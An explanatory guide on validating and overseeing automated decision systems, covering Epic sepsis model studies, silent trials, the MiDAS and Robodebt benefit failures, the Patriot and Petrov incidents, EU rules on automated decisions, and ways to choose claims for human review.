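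The meta-analysis covered 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools. It found a pooled AUROC of 0.65 for the first sepsis model, well below the range Epic reported. The tools that predict readmission and death within a year also performed worse than Epic had reported. However, the tool that predicts deterioration on the ward had an AUROC of 0.79, almost the same as Epic's figure of 0.80, so a vendor's figure can be accurate. Every tool's results varied so much between sites that the average is a poor guide to how it will perform at any one hospital. Patel and colleagues advise hospitals to, at a minimum, run these models silently before using them for care.

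### The current model and Epic's reply

Epic replied that the meta-analysis mostly covered its first-generation models. According to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, a spokesperson added that the current sepsis model has built-in "localization capabilities" and that researchers had independently validated it at four health systems. Localisation here means training the model on a hospital's own records. The company also said it already advises customers to validate and customise models locally.

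The point about versions is fair, because all the sepsis studies in the pooled estimate tested the original model. The study Epic referred to, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), covered 227,091 encounters, and the current model performed better than the original at every site. But the current model's results still differed a good deal between sites, even though each site had first tuned it on its own patients.

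| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. The last row concerns missing blood counts. The model's scores are unreliable in the first hour unless a complete blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. At Michigan, a threshold that caught 60% of the remaining cases would have caught only about 42% of all cases. A vendor's AUROC can't account for how quickly a particular hospital's laboratory returns blood counts.

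The PPVs in the table count each hospital stay once. Staff may get several alerts during one stay, and if each prediction has to come true within four hours, the PPV drops to 2–4%. Wong and colleagues suggest silencing repeat alerts, which would reduce their number but not make them more accurate. All four sites were already using the model for care during the study, so alerts could have influenced who received antibiotics and cultures, and therefore who counted as having sepsis. Sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels, which makes a large effect less likely.

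The silent trial at Mass General Brigham avoided that difficulty. Staff there trained the model on about 250,000 local patient encounters from 2023. It then scored every adult patient every 15 minutes between March and August 2024. Its AUROC of 0.89 was slightly above the 0.84 to 0.88 that Epic had reported from its own three test sites. Unlike its predecessor, the model did about as well on predictions made before doctors ordered cultures or antibiotics. Its AUROC fell to 0.75 on predictions made before the first order for lactate, a blood test doctors often use when they suspect sepsis.

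Even so, the model would have created a lot of work for staff. At the threshold of 9, it caught 82.4% of sepsis cases, with a median warning of 3.4 hours, but it flagged 21.2% of all encounters, and staff would have had to evaluate 8.7 flagged encounters to find one case. No threshold gave a PPV above 50%. The model's measured performance also depended on the definition of sepsis. For the same patients and scores, the AUROC was 0.94 under the definition US hospitals use for quality reporting, 0.89 under the one the model was trained on, and 0.85 under one designed for public health surveillance. A hospital that buys the model to improve its quality scores should therefore test it against a different definition than a hospital that buys it to treat patients earlier.

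Neither study measured whether patients did better because of the model. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original version, so the older results remain relevant to them.

### Why one model travelled and another did not

Duke University developed another sepsis model, Sepsis Watch, and has used it in routine care since November 2018. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested it on old records from four emergency departments in Ohio, and it did well at all four. In *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026), German researchers applied a model trained on US intensive care records to intensive care units in Berlin, where it did much worse than it had in the US.

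| | Sepsis Watch | Intensive care model |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Duke University Hospital, 2014–2015 | Public US intensive care dataset |
| New setting | 205,005 emergency visits in Ohio | 40,132 intensive care admissions in Berlin |
| Share with sepsis | 3.4% | 10.3% |
| AUROC on home data | 0.88, and 0.94 on a later period | 0.84 |
| AUROC in the new setting | 0.906 to 0.960 | 0.67 |

Part of the contrast comes from the type of patient. An emergency department sees people with sprained ankles as well as people with failing organs, so the sickest stand out. In intensive care, nearly everyone has abnormal readings. Epic's current model showed the same pattern within one group of hospitals, with an AUROC of 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance*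 reports that, within a single institution, 95.1% of clinical variables had a statistically significant link with sepsis in the emergency department, compared with 37.7% in intensive care. Significance also depends on how many patients each department has, so these percentages may exaggerate the difference.

This helps explain why the Berlin figure is lower than the Ohio ones. It can't explain the fall from 0.84 to 0.67, because the model's home data also came from intensive care. At least two differences between the American and German records could explain that fall. The Berlin dataset had no microbiology results, so the researchers inferred infection from at least three days of antibiotics, which changes who counts as a case. The model also used information about which measurements were missing. This can be a useful clue where doctors order a test only when they are worried, but a hospital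 with different testing habits will have different gaps. The Ohio researchers, by contrast, used the existing Sepsis Watch definition of sepsis. Several of them also worked at Duke, which may have helped them match the Ohio data to the model's inputs but also made the test less than fully independent.

An AUROC also depends on the scoring method. The Berlin figure of 0.67 comes from checking every hourly prediction against what happened in the following six hours. When the researchers scored one prediction per patient, made six hours before sepsis began, the same model on the same dataset got 0.61. A hospital comparing two vendors' AUROCs should first check that both used the same method.

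A steady AUROC doesn't guarantee steady results in use either. The preprint of the Ohio study, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, reports the sensitivity at each site when the threshold is set so that 20% of alerts are right. Sensitivity was 76.2% at the main hospital's emergency department but only 27.0% at Green, a standalone department that had the highest AUROC of the four sites (0.960). Sepsis was probably rarer at Green, so getting 20% of alerts right required a much stricter threshold.

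### How silent trials are run in practice

There is no agreed way to run a silent trial. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Lana Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) found 891 articles published since 2015, of which 75 described trials that met its criteria. The articles used different names for this kind of test, gave different reasons for doing it and reported different things. Most reported the AUROC, PPV or similar figures. Far fewer reported whether anyone had checked the outputs against the actual conditions of patients at the site, and the thoroughness of those checks varied widely. The articles gave relatively little attention to the people who would use the system.

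A supplier's statement that it ran a silent trial is weak evidence for a buyer until the supplier explains what it compared the outputs with. For example, measuring agreement with caseworkers wouldn't reveal the claims that the system and the caseworkers both got wrong. A trial report should at least state which cases the trial included, how many lacked data, how long the outputs took to arrive, and who established the right answers and how.

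In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), Tikhomirov says that some trials focused on measures that weren't clinically useful. Project CANAIRI, an international group, is working on guidance. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) set out the group's case for local evaluation in *Artificial intelligence in context*. Its leader, Melissa McCradden, would like silent trials to be mandatory before hospitals adopt AI tools.

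### Whether small sites can afford it

Making such trials mandatory would be hard on small organisations. A rural hospital may have no data scientist, and it sees few cases of any one condition. The Mass General Brigham trial included two small "critical access" hospitals, which together had 11,215 encounters and 102 cases of sepsis in five and a half months. Epic recommends at least 35,000 encounters for localising its current model. The two hospitals would need about 17 months to collect that many, even if they pooled their records. Valan and colleagues also point out that local tuning takes expertise, staff and computing power.

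These figures are for retraining a model, though, and checking one takes less. Sites can also reduce the work each has to do by sharing it, as seven NHS trusts in Greater Manchester did in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (Bramley, Sharman and colleagues, 2026). The study examined which findings by an AI system should move a chest X-ray up the queue. Only about 1% of X-rays ordered by family doctors show lung cancer, so a single trust would have waited a long time for enough cases. The researchers instead ran the system on old X-rays from 1,282 patients with confirmed cancer to estimate its sensitivity, then ran it silently for two months on 13,802 new X-rays to see how many it would flag.

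With the settings they chose, the system caught 95.9% of the known cancers and flagged 21.6% of the new X-rays. The estimated positive predictive value (PPV) was 4.4%, or one cancer for every 23 X-rays flagged. The spreadsheet they used is free for other NHS sites.

The savings meant losing some information. The researchers assumed that 1% of the new X-rays showed cancer instead of checking each one. They also left out cancers that the original radiologist had not noticed, so the sensitivity figure can't show whether the system would catch cancers that people miss. Some of the researchers work for the system's supplier. Pooling can also hide a trust where the system does badly, which is a concern given how much results varied among the nine hospitals using Epic's first model.

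A small site can therefore take accuracy figures from a similar site, provided that the patients, the definition of a case and the software version match. It has to collect its own evidence about its data feeds, laboratory delays and staffing, but this is the easiest evidence to collect. A hospital could run a sepsis model silently for two weeks and count the alerts to see whether the nurses on duty could respond to them all, without having to establish which patients had sepsis. A benefits office with 40 claims a day could have one caseworker decide every claim independently for two weeks, which would give it 400 claims to compare with the software's answers. Retesting after launch can add to that number. If a site can't manage even a two-week test, it has no local evidence for letting the system act alone, and a person should go on deciding every case.

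## Choosing what kind of human check the deployment needs

If the benefits software passes its local tests on salaried claims, the office still has to decide which claims a person will review, and when. A caseworker could read every application before the letter goes out, or read only those whose applicants complain afterwards. Both count as "human oversight", but they protect applicants to very different degrees.

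### Five arrangements

| Arrangement | What a person looks at | Staff needed in the benefits office | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review before every decision | All 1,000 applications a day | 25 caseworkers | Those the reviewers approve |
| Review of flagged cases | Applications that a rule or score picks out, say 120 a day | 3 caseworkers | Those that look routine |
| Review on appeal | Applications whose applicants object | Depends on the number of appeals | Those nobody contests |
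| Audit of a sample | 20 random decisions a day, after the event | Half a caseworker's time | Nearly all of them, for the applicants concerned |
| No automation | All 1,000 applications a day | 25 caseworkers | The caseworkers' own |

Reviewing every decision costs as much as working without the software, unless seeing the software's answer makes caseworkers faster or more accurate. If checking a proposed decision took four minutes instead of 12, nine caseworkers could review them all. But a caseworker who spends four minutes on a file may not have opened the bank statements.

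Appeals take little caseworker time because most people never make one, but this also leaves many errors uncorrected. Suppose 50 of the software's 80 daily errors are wrong refusals and 30 are wrong grants. Applicants who receive money by mistake have little reason to appeal and may not know about the mistake. If two in five of the wrongly refused applicants appeal, and caseworkers decide all of those appeals correctly, they correct 20 errors and the other 60 remain.

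An audit helps the day's applicants even less, since 20 random decisions will contain one or two errors on average. But after 50 working days the office has 1,000 checked decisions, enough to estimate the error rate to within about two percentage points. An audit can also find errors like the hospital porter's misread payslip, which no confidence score would flag and which the porter would not appeal.

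The office can combine these arrangements and use different ones for grants and refusals. Its choice depends on whether it can undo a wrong decision, whether the applicant can notice and contest it, how much time there is, and whether a person would decide better than the software. Four cases from benefits administration and missile defence illustrate these considerations. All four involved automated systems, but not all automated systems use machine learning; the central calculation in Australia's Robodebt scheme was a division by 26. The choice of human check is much the same with or without machine learning, because somebody must still decide whether a person will review the system's output before it takes effect.

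### Whether a wrong decision can be undone: MiDAS

An organisation can check decisions after they take effect if it can reverse the wrong ones quickly and completely. Michigan's unemployment agency could reverse its decisions, but too slowly to prevent harm. In 2013 it introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to detect fraud in unemployment benefit claims. Until August 2015, the system could issue a fraud finding without a person examining the case. The Associated Press (2017) reported that a state review of 22,427 cases found that 93% of the findings the computer had made by itself were wrong. According to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024), the system wrongly accused about 40,000 people, who then lost their benefits.

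Michigan later reviewed more than 62,000 cases in which people had not appealed a fraud penalty. It reversed about 44,000 of them and began refunding $20.8 million, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017). By then, some of the findings were nearly four years old, and a refund came too late to cover rent due in the meantime. People waited nearly nine years for a separate $20 million legal settlement, according to the Ford School. An organisation judging whether its decisions are reversible should ask how long a reversal takes and what the person loses while waiting.

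A caseworker could have spotted some of these errors from the file. Northern Express describes a claimant named Martin, who had a part-time job and had to report her pay every week. Her employer paid her every two weeks, so she reported half of each payment as her weekly income. The employer reported what she actually earned each week, the figures didn't match, and MiDAS classified the mismatch as fraud. Martin needed a year and a half to clear her name. A caseworker who added up the two weeks would have had good reason to suspect an innocent explanation, and could have phoned her to ask.

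In other cases the file was incomplete. Records described in Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* point to a data-importing fault that often led the system to accuse people without all the information it needed. A caseworker could have held such a file until the missing data arrived.

Staff involvement did not solve the problem, however. The state also reviewed a batch of 28,000 cases that the computer had identified "with some staff involvement" (Associated Press, 2017). About halfway through, the State of Michigan (2017) had overturned 6,872 of 14,454 findings, or 47.5%. That is much lower than 93%, but the two batches may have contained different kinds of case, so the gap does not measure how much the staff helped.

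In 72% of those reversals, the agency had averaged a claimant's wages over a quarter to show that they had worked in a week for which they reported no wages. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this practice. A caseworker who applied the same rule would have made the same mistake, however carefully they read the file. Somebody needed to check the rule itself once, before the agency applied it to thousands of people.

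For accusations of fraud, it makes sense to have a person review every adverse finding before it is issued, and to let that person question the rule behind it. Michigan stopped issuing automatic findings in August 2015 and had trained staff make them instead.

### Whether the person can notice and contest it: Robodebt

Nobody had contested the 44,000 findings that Michigan reversed in its final review, so correcting errors only on appeal would have left them all in place. Some people may never have had a fair chance to appeal. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found the agency had failed to notify accused people properly in 2014, so they could not appeal in time.

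People affected by Australia's Robodebt scheme did learn of the decisions against them, but had trouble proving them wrong. The government used the scheme to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits, going back to the 2010–11 financial year. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's data showed income for the whole year. The scheme divided the annual figure by 26 and compared the result with the person's reported income, as Information Age explains. If the numbers differed, the scheme could automatically raise a debt.

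Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job. They claimed benefits for the other 13 fortnights and correctly reported no income. Averaged over the year, their A$26,000 income comes to A$1,000 a fortnight, so they appear to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight they claimed. People with irregular work were the most exposed to this error, and they are also among those most likely to need benefits.

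The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, found that income averaging as used in the scheme was neither accurate nor lawful. In a preface reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes wrote that averaging, when the department used it without other evidence, was a "patently unreliable methodology". According to Information Age, about 526,000 people received debt notices.

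Once the department had raised a debt, the recipient had a right to object but had to disprove the debt. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes people trying to obtain bank statements and payslips from several years earlier, even though the department had the power to demand those records itself. The records were easier for the department to get. Someone who had worked in a café that had since closed, for example, might have had no way to get them.

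A caseworker could have recognised that a yearly total is weak evidence of what someone earned in a particular fortnight. They could have asked the employer for payslips, used the department's legal powers if the employer refused, and dropped the case if the records no longer existed. A lawyer could have stopped the calculation even earlier. One lawyer told the Law Society Journal that nobody can establish a person's income in a past fortnight by averaging an annual figure.

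Complaints alone did not stop the scheme. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, dates the heavy public criticism to the end of 2016, while debts based solely on averaging continued until November 2019. A successful appeal cancels one person's debt, but it protects others only if the agency treats it as evidence that the rule may be wrong and reviews every case in which the rule was used.

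The Royal Commission recommended a clear path to review, a plain-language explanation of how automated decisions work, and access for independent experts to the rules and algorithms, according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. These measures would make appeals easier to use. An organisation that wants to rely on appeals should also have the evidence for its decision before acting on it, and should leave the person's money alone until the appeal is over. If it can't do both, it needs a human check before the decision takes effect.

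### How much time there is: the Patriot shootdowns

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. On 2 April another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Patriot uses radar and a computer to track and classify objects in the sky. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) reports that the system had wrongly identified both aircraft as enemy missiles.

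A human crew decided to fire at the Tornado. According to an accident summary from the UK Ministry of Defence, the crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at them. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer automatically, and got no reply. The object met all the criteria for a missile, so they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. FlightGlobal reports that the aircraft's identification equipment had failed without anyone noticing.

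Accounts of the timing differ. The Cove, an Australian Army publication, says three minutes passed between the classification and the destruction of the aircraft. A newspaper report in the AI Incident Database says the crew had 60 seconds to decide. Even three minutes would have been very little time to investigate, especially because parts of the battery's communications system were still on their way to the region.

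Some of the relevant knowledge was available long before that. In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, pointed out that the US and Britain controlled the skies over Iraq, so almost any aircraft there had to be theirs. But the Patriot's programmed criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile covered missiles from all over the world. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

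The crew could have waited, and the board thought the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if the symbol had represented a real missile, waiting might have killed the crew. Nobody can sensibly weigh those risks in one minute, so the people who write the rules of engagement have to do it beforehand.

After the shootdowns, commanders barred crews from using Patriot's fully automatic mode, according to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*. Requiring a person to approve each launch would not by itself have saved the Tornado, because a person had already approved that launch. Coyle suggested stricter rules for firing, at least until the system could tell aircraft from missiles.

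When there is too little time for a person to learn anything new, organisations have to apply human judgement in advance, by setting limits on what the system may do and choosing its default action. A driverless car can often stop and wait for help, but missile defence has no equally safe default because holding fire can also kill people. The benefits office has up to ten working days for most claims, so it can't cite lack of time as a reason to skip review.

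### Whether a person would decide better: Petrov

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow when the satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The satellite had in fact picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds.

Petrov later explained his reasoning to David Hoffman in an interview that *The Washington Post* published in 1999. He did not expect anyone to start a nuclear war with only five missiles, because the other side would still be able to respond. He also distrusted the new satellite system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The system reported what its sensors appeared to show, and Petrov could check that report against his knowledge of nuclear strategy, the system's short history, and a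 separate set of instruments.

The benefits office can judge whether review will help by listing what the reviewer will know that the software doesn't. A caseworker who can phone an employer and open the original bank statements may well correct the software. A caseworker who sees only the same scanned payslip, with "refuse" and a confidence score beside it, has much less to work with. The Patriot crew were closer to the second caseworker's position, since most of what they knew about the object came from the screen.

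Petrov's case can't show that people generally outperform automated warnings. He is famous because he turned out to be right, and he told Hoffman that his decision was partly a guess. An officer with the same doubts might dismiss a real attack that began with a few missiles. Some of Petrov's reasoning could have gone into the system, for example as a rule that radar must confirm a small launch before the centre treats it as an attack.

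The office's local tests already include independent decisions by caseworkers, so it can use those results instead of arguing from one famous case. Suppose an expert panel finds that ordinary caseworkers get 93% of self-employed claims right, while the software gets 65%. Sending those claims to caseworkers is clearly worthwhile. If caseworkers get 94% of salaried claims right and the software gets 95%, having caseworkers decide all of them again would mostly replace the software's errors with their own. Review would then need to focus on the claims that caseworkers decide more accurately than the software.

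### Putting the considerations together

| Situation | Suitable check |
|---|---|
| An error is hard to undo, there is time, and a person would decide better | Review before every decision of that kind |
| Most errors fall in groups or cases that the system can recognise | Review of flagged cases, plus an audit of the rest |
| An error is easy to undo, and the affected person will notice it and can contest it | Review on appeal, plus an audit |
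| An error does little harm, and a person would do no better | Audit of a sample |
| An error is hard to undo, and no one can catch it in time | No automation, or automation within much narrower limits |

The last row does not settle cases like missile defence, where refusing to automate may be more dangerous than automating. In such cases, the automated system has to be compared with what people would achieve unaided in the same few seconds.

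The benefits office should treat grants and refusals separately. If it wrongly grants a claim, it can limit the damage by catching the error after the first payment, but someone wrongly refused can lose their home while they appeal. Applicants know when they have been refused, but they may not know that the software misread a payslip. The office has ten days, and a caseworker can check the original documents. Refusals therefore belong in the first row of the table.

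Suppose the software proposes to refuse 200 of the 900 salaried claims each day. Caseworkers would review those 200, decide the 100 self-employed claims themselves, and audit 20 of the automatic grants. At 12 minutes each, these 320 cases would take eight caseworkers, far fewer than the 25 needed to review every claim but five more than the office has assigned. If the office can't find them, it will have to automate less or accept slower service for applicants. The supplier's projected savings should reflect this before anyone signs a contract.

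### The legal minimum in the European Union

The law may require a human check even where this analysis would not. For organisations covered by EU law, the main rule in force is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes this as a general ban with listed exceptions.

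An organisation may use such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. In practice, this can mean that a person reviews the decision only on appeal. A refusal of benefits has legal effects, so the benefits office could let software refuse claims on its own only in one of these three cases, most likely under a national law written for the purpose.

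In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for organisations to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee sign off whatever the computer proposes. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the bank made the decision about the loan. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. In this case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time.

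The ruling did not set a percentage at which reliance becomes strong. Still, a benefits office whose caseworkers approved 99% of the software's proposed refusals in a few seconds each would struggle to argue that people were making the decisions. The office should be able to show what its caseworkers examine and how often they disagree with the software.

Article 22 may change, because the European Commission has proposed replacing its ban with a more permissive rule as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects to the change and reports in *The Digital Omnibus* that a first compromise draft among the member states dropped it. The member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, and Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Daten-Omnibus* that the European Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027. Negotiations can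 begin only after that (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Until the institutions agree on a new text, the existing Article 22 applies.

The EU AI Act adds separate duties for systems it classes as high-risk, which include systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. Article 14 covers how the supplier designs the system. As set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to:

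- understand its abilities and limits well enough to notice anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- stop the system safely.

The human oversight measures required by Article 14 of the EU AI Act must be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. The article does not generally require a person to approve each decision, but for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. The law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

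The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An office that gives the job to a temporary clerk who can't overturn a refusal would not meet this requirement. The organisation must also monitor the system, suspend its use if there is reason to think it presents a risk of the kind the Act defines, and tell people when a high-risk system makes or assists with decisions about them.

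Neither article applies yet. A 2026 amendment delayed both without changing their wording, and the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the new dates:

| System | When Articles 14 and 26 apply |
|---|---|
| High-risk because of its use, such as deciding eligibility for benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as many medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
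| Already in use before the relevant date | Only if its design changes significantly after that date |
| Already in use before the relevant date, and intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The recitals to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attribute the heavier-than-expected compliance burden to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Because of the delay, a benefits office that launches its software in early 2027 could run it for more than three years before the AI Act's oversight duties apply, though the GDPR applies from the first day.

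### Green's case against relying on oversight rules

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, doubts that rules requiring human oversight of government algorithms protect people. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 such policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by computers, some stress that officials must be free to override the output, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful". All of them rely on people to notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes.

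Green argues that the evidence does not support this assumption. In experiments and practice, people often accept wrong outputs, and when they override an algorithm, they often make the decision worse. Training them or showing them explanations has not reliably fixed this. If so, adding a person to a flawed system may leave most of its errors in place.

Green also claims that such rules can do harm. An agency that could not defend a system on its merits can point to the official who has the final say. The system then looks safe enough to adopt, and the agency avoids asking whether it should use an algorithm for that decision at all. When something goes wrong, the official may take the blame for a mistake that the supplier and senior managers made likely.

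The cases above give this argument some support. A crew approved the launch at the Tornado, and nearly half of the reviewed Michigan findings with staff involvement were wrong. Robodebt's fault lay in its method, so officials who checked each calculation would have confirmed that the annual income had been divided correctly. One lawyer quoted by IDM still took the basic message of the Robodebt report to be that there should have been a human in the loop. Holmes also found remarkably little interest in ensuring that the scheme was legal.

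Green's evidence concerns particular tasks and ways of presenting the output, so a better arrangement might get better results. Petrov had independent information and a reason to distrust the system, which many reviewers lack. The AI Act also does more than require a person's involvement, since it mentions automation bias and requires reviewers to have competence, authority and support. This answers part of the objection, but a reviewer who knows about automation bias can still approve a wrong refusal, and neither article sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

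Another reply is that human review has benefits besides accuracy. Martin might have wanted someone to hear her explanation even if that person made as many errors as the computer. An official can also explain the decision, answer for it and notice when the same complaint keeps coming up. These are good reasons to guarantee everyone access to a person with authority, but they don't justify telling the public that the person makes the system accurate.

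Removing the human check would also be a mistake. Michigan did so and produced tens of thousands of false accusations. Green instead proposes that, before adopting a system, an agency should have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and provide evidence that the planned form of human oversight works. The public, or a body accountable to it, would then review that justification and decide whether to approve the system.

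This puts the burden of proof on the organisation that wants to automate, whereas Robodebt put it on the recipients. But small agencies may not be able to run convincing studies, and reviewers may behave differently after the study ends, when the queue is long. A strict standard could also keep a poor manual process running while a better automated one waits for approval, because no one asks the existing caseworkers to prove that they decide well. The fairest version would hold the manual and automated processes to the same test and compare their errors.

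For decisions that can take away someone's income, Green's demand still seems reasonable, and the benefits office could meet much of it at modest cost. The office can take 40 wrong refusals found in its silent trial, mix them with correct ones, and have caseworkers review the batch without knowing which are which. If they catch 35 of the wrong refusals, the office has some evidence that reviewing refusals protects applicants. If they catch only ten, it should change the review or stop the software from proposing refusals, even if the law allows it to propose them.

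## Recognising inputs the system should not decide alone

If caseworkers review only some of the claims, the benefits office needs a way to select those claims before it sends the decision letters. It can build the signals for selecting them in order of difficulty, starting with rules that need no machine learning. Some signals give a yes or no, while others give a score, and the office escalates a claim when the score crosses a threshold.

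### Exclusion rules

Most of the office's exclusion rules come from its operating conditions. For example, one rule sends every self-employed applicant's claim straight to a caseworker. The software applies these rules before the model runs, so a high confidence score can't override them.

Rules work best when they rely on facts that staff can establish in advance. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) tested Google's software for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, at nine primary care sites in Thailand. The study excluded patients who had already been diagnosed with severe retinopathy, had previously had laser treatment or surgery on the retina, or had another eye disease that needed a specialist. A nurse can check all of these without judging a photograph. The study used this list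 to select participants, but a clinic could use a similar one to send patients directly to a specialist.

The office can add rules as it finds mistakes. Suppose an audit turns up the hospital porter whose weekly payslip the software read as a monthly one. The porter's pay then looks about a quarter of what the tax authority has on record, so the office can escalate every claim where the two figures differ by more than half. This rule catches the error even though the software was 98% confident, because it uses a second source of information and ignores the software's confidence. But rules cover only the cases someone thought to include, so claims under last month's new disability scheme will get through until someone adds the scheme to the list.

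### Checks on input quality

A quality check tests whether the software can read the input. For a photographed payslip, it might measure sharpness, brightness and resolution, and reject the photo if any of these falls below a set limit. This will catch a payslip photographed in poor light, but it won't catch a sharp photo of the wrong document.

Limits chosen on clean data can reject a large share of real inputs, as Google found in Thailand. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, the country had around 4.5 million patients with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist elsewhere, a process that could take ten weeks. Google's software could in principle give a result in under ten minutes.

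For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that used the system. Google had trained it on high-quality images and designed it to reject poor ones. The nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of their images. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for patients without a car and those who couldn't easily take time off work. Nurses wasted time retaking images, and some believed the rejected ones showed no disease.

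The software was accurate when it gave a result. In the study by Raumviboonsuk and colleagues, it caught 91.4% of vision-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who read the images. Much of the harm came from what happened after the software rejected an image. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) describes how the researchers changed this step by having eye specialists review ungradable images alongside the patient's medical records, instead of referring patients automatically. This avoided some unnecessary journeys without lowering the image quality threshold.

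Another remedy is to ask for a better image while the patient is still there. The system in *Real-world evaluation of smartphone-based artificial intelligence to screen for diabetic retinopathy* warns the user about a poor image and prompts a retake. It also grades every image, even poor ones, so a clinic that ignores the warning still gets a grade, which may be wrong. The benefits office could check phone photos at upload, when the applicant still has the payslip to hand.

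Buyers should ask whether a supplier's accuracy figure includes rejected inputs. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* cites a review in which about 30 studies of eye screening left ungradable images out of their results. If software rejects a fifth of all images and reads 95% of the rest correctly, it gives a correct result for only 76% of all images.

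### Distance, density and energy

An out-of-distribution detector scores how much an input differs from the training data. Many detectors use the model's features, the numbers a neural network computes from an input just before its final step. That step turns the features into a score, called a logit, for each possible answer. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) and *CORE* (2026) describe the main types of detector.

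| Score | Formula | When a claim looks unusual |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | smallest value, over answers c, of (z − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μ_c) | Its features z are far from the average features μ_c for every answer, given their normal spread S |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | distance from z to the k-th closest training case | Few training claims have similar features |
| Density | −log p(x) | A statistical model of the training data gives the input x a low probability |
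| Energy | −log[sum over answers k of exp(f_k)] | Its logits f_k are all low |

Mahalanobis distance measures how far a case is from the average in units of normal variation. If payslips in the training data had ten lines on average, with a standard deviation of two, a 16-line payslip would be three standard deviations from the average. The full formula does this for hundreds of features at once and accounts for features that tend to rise and fall together.

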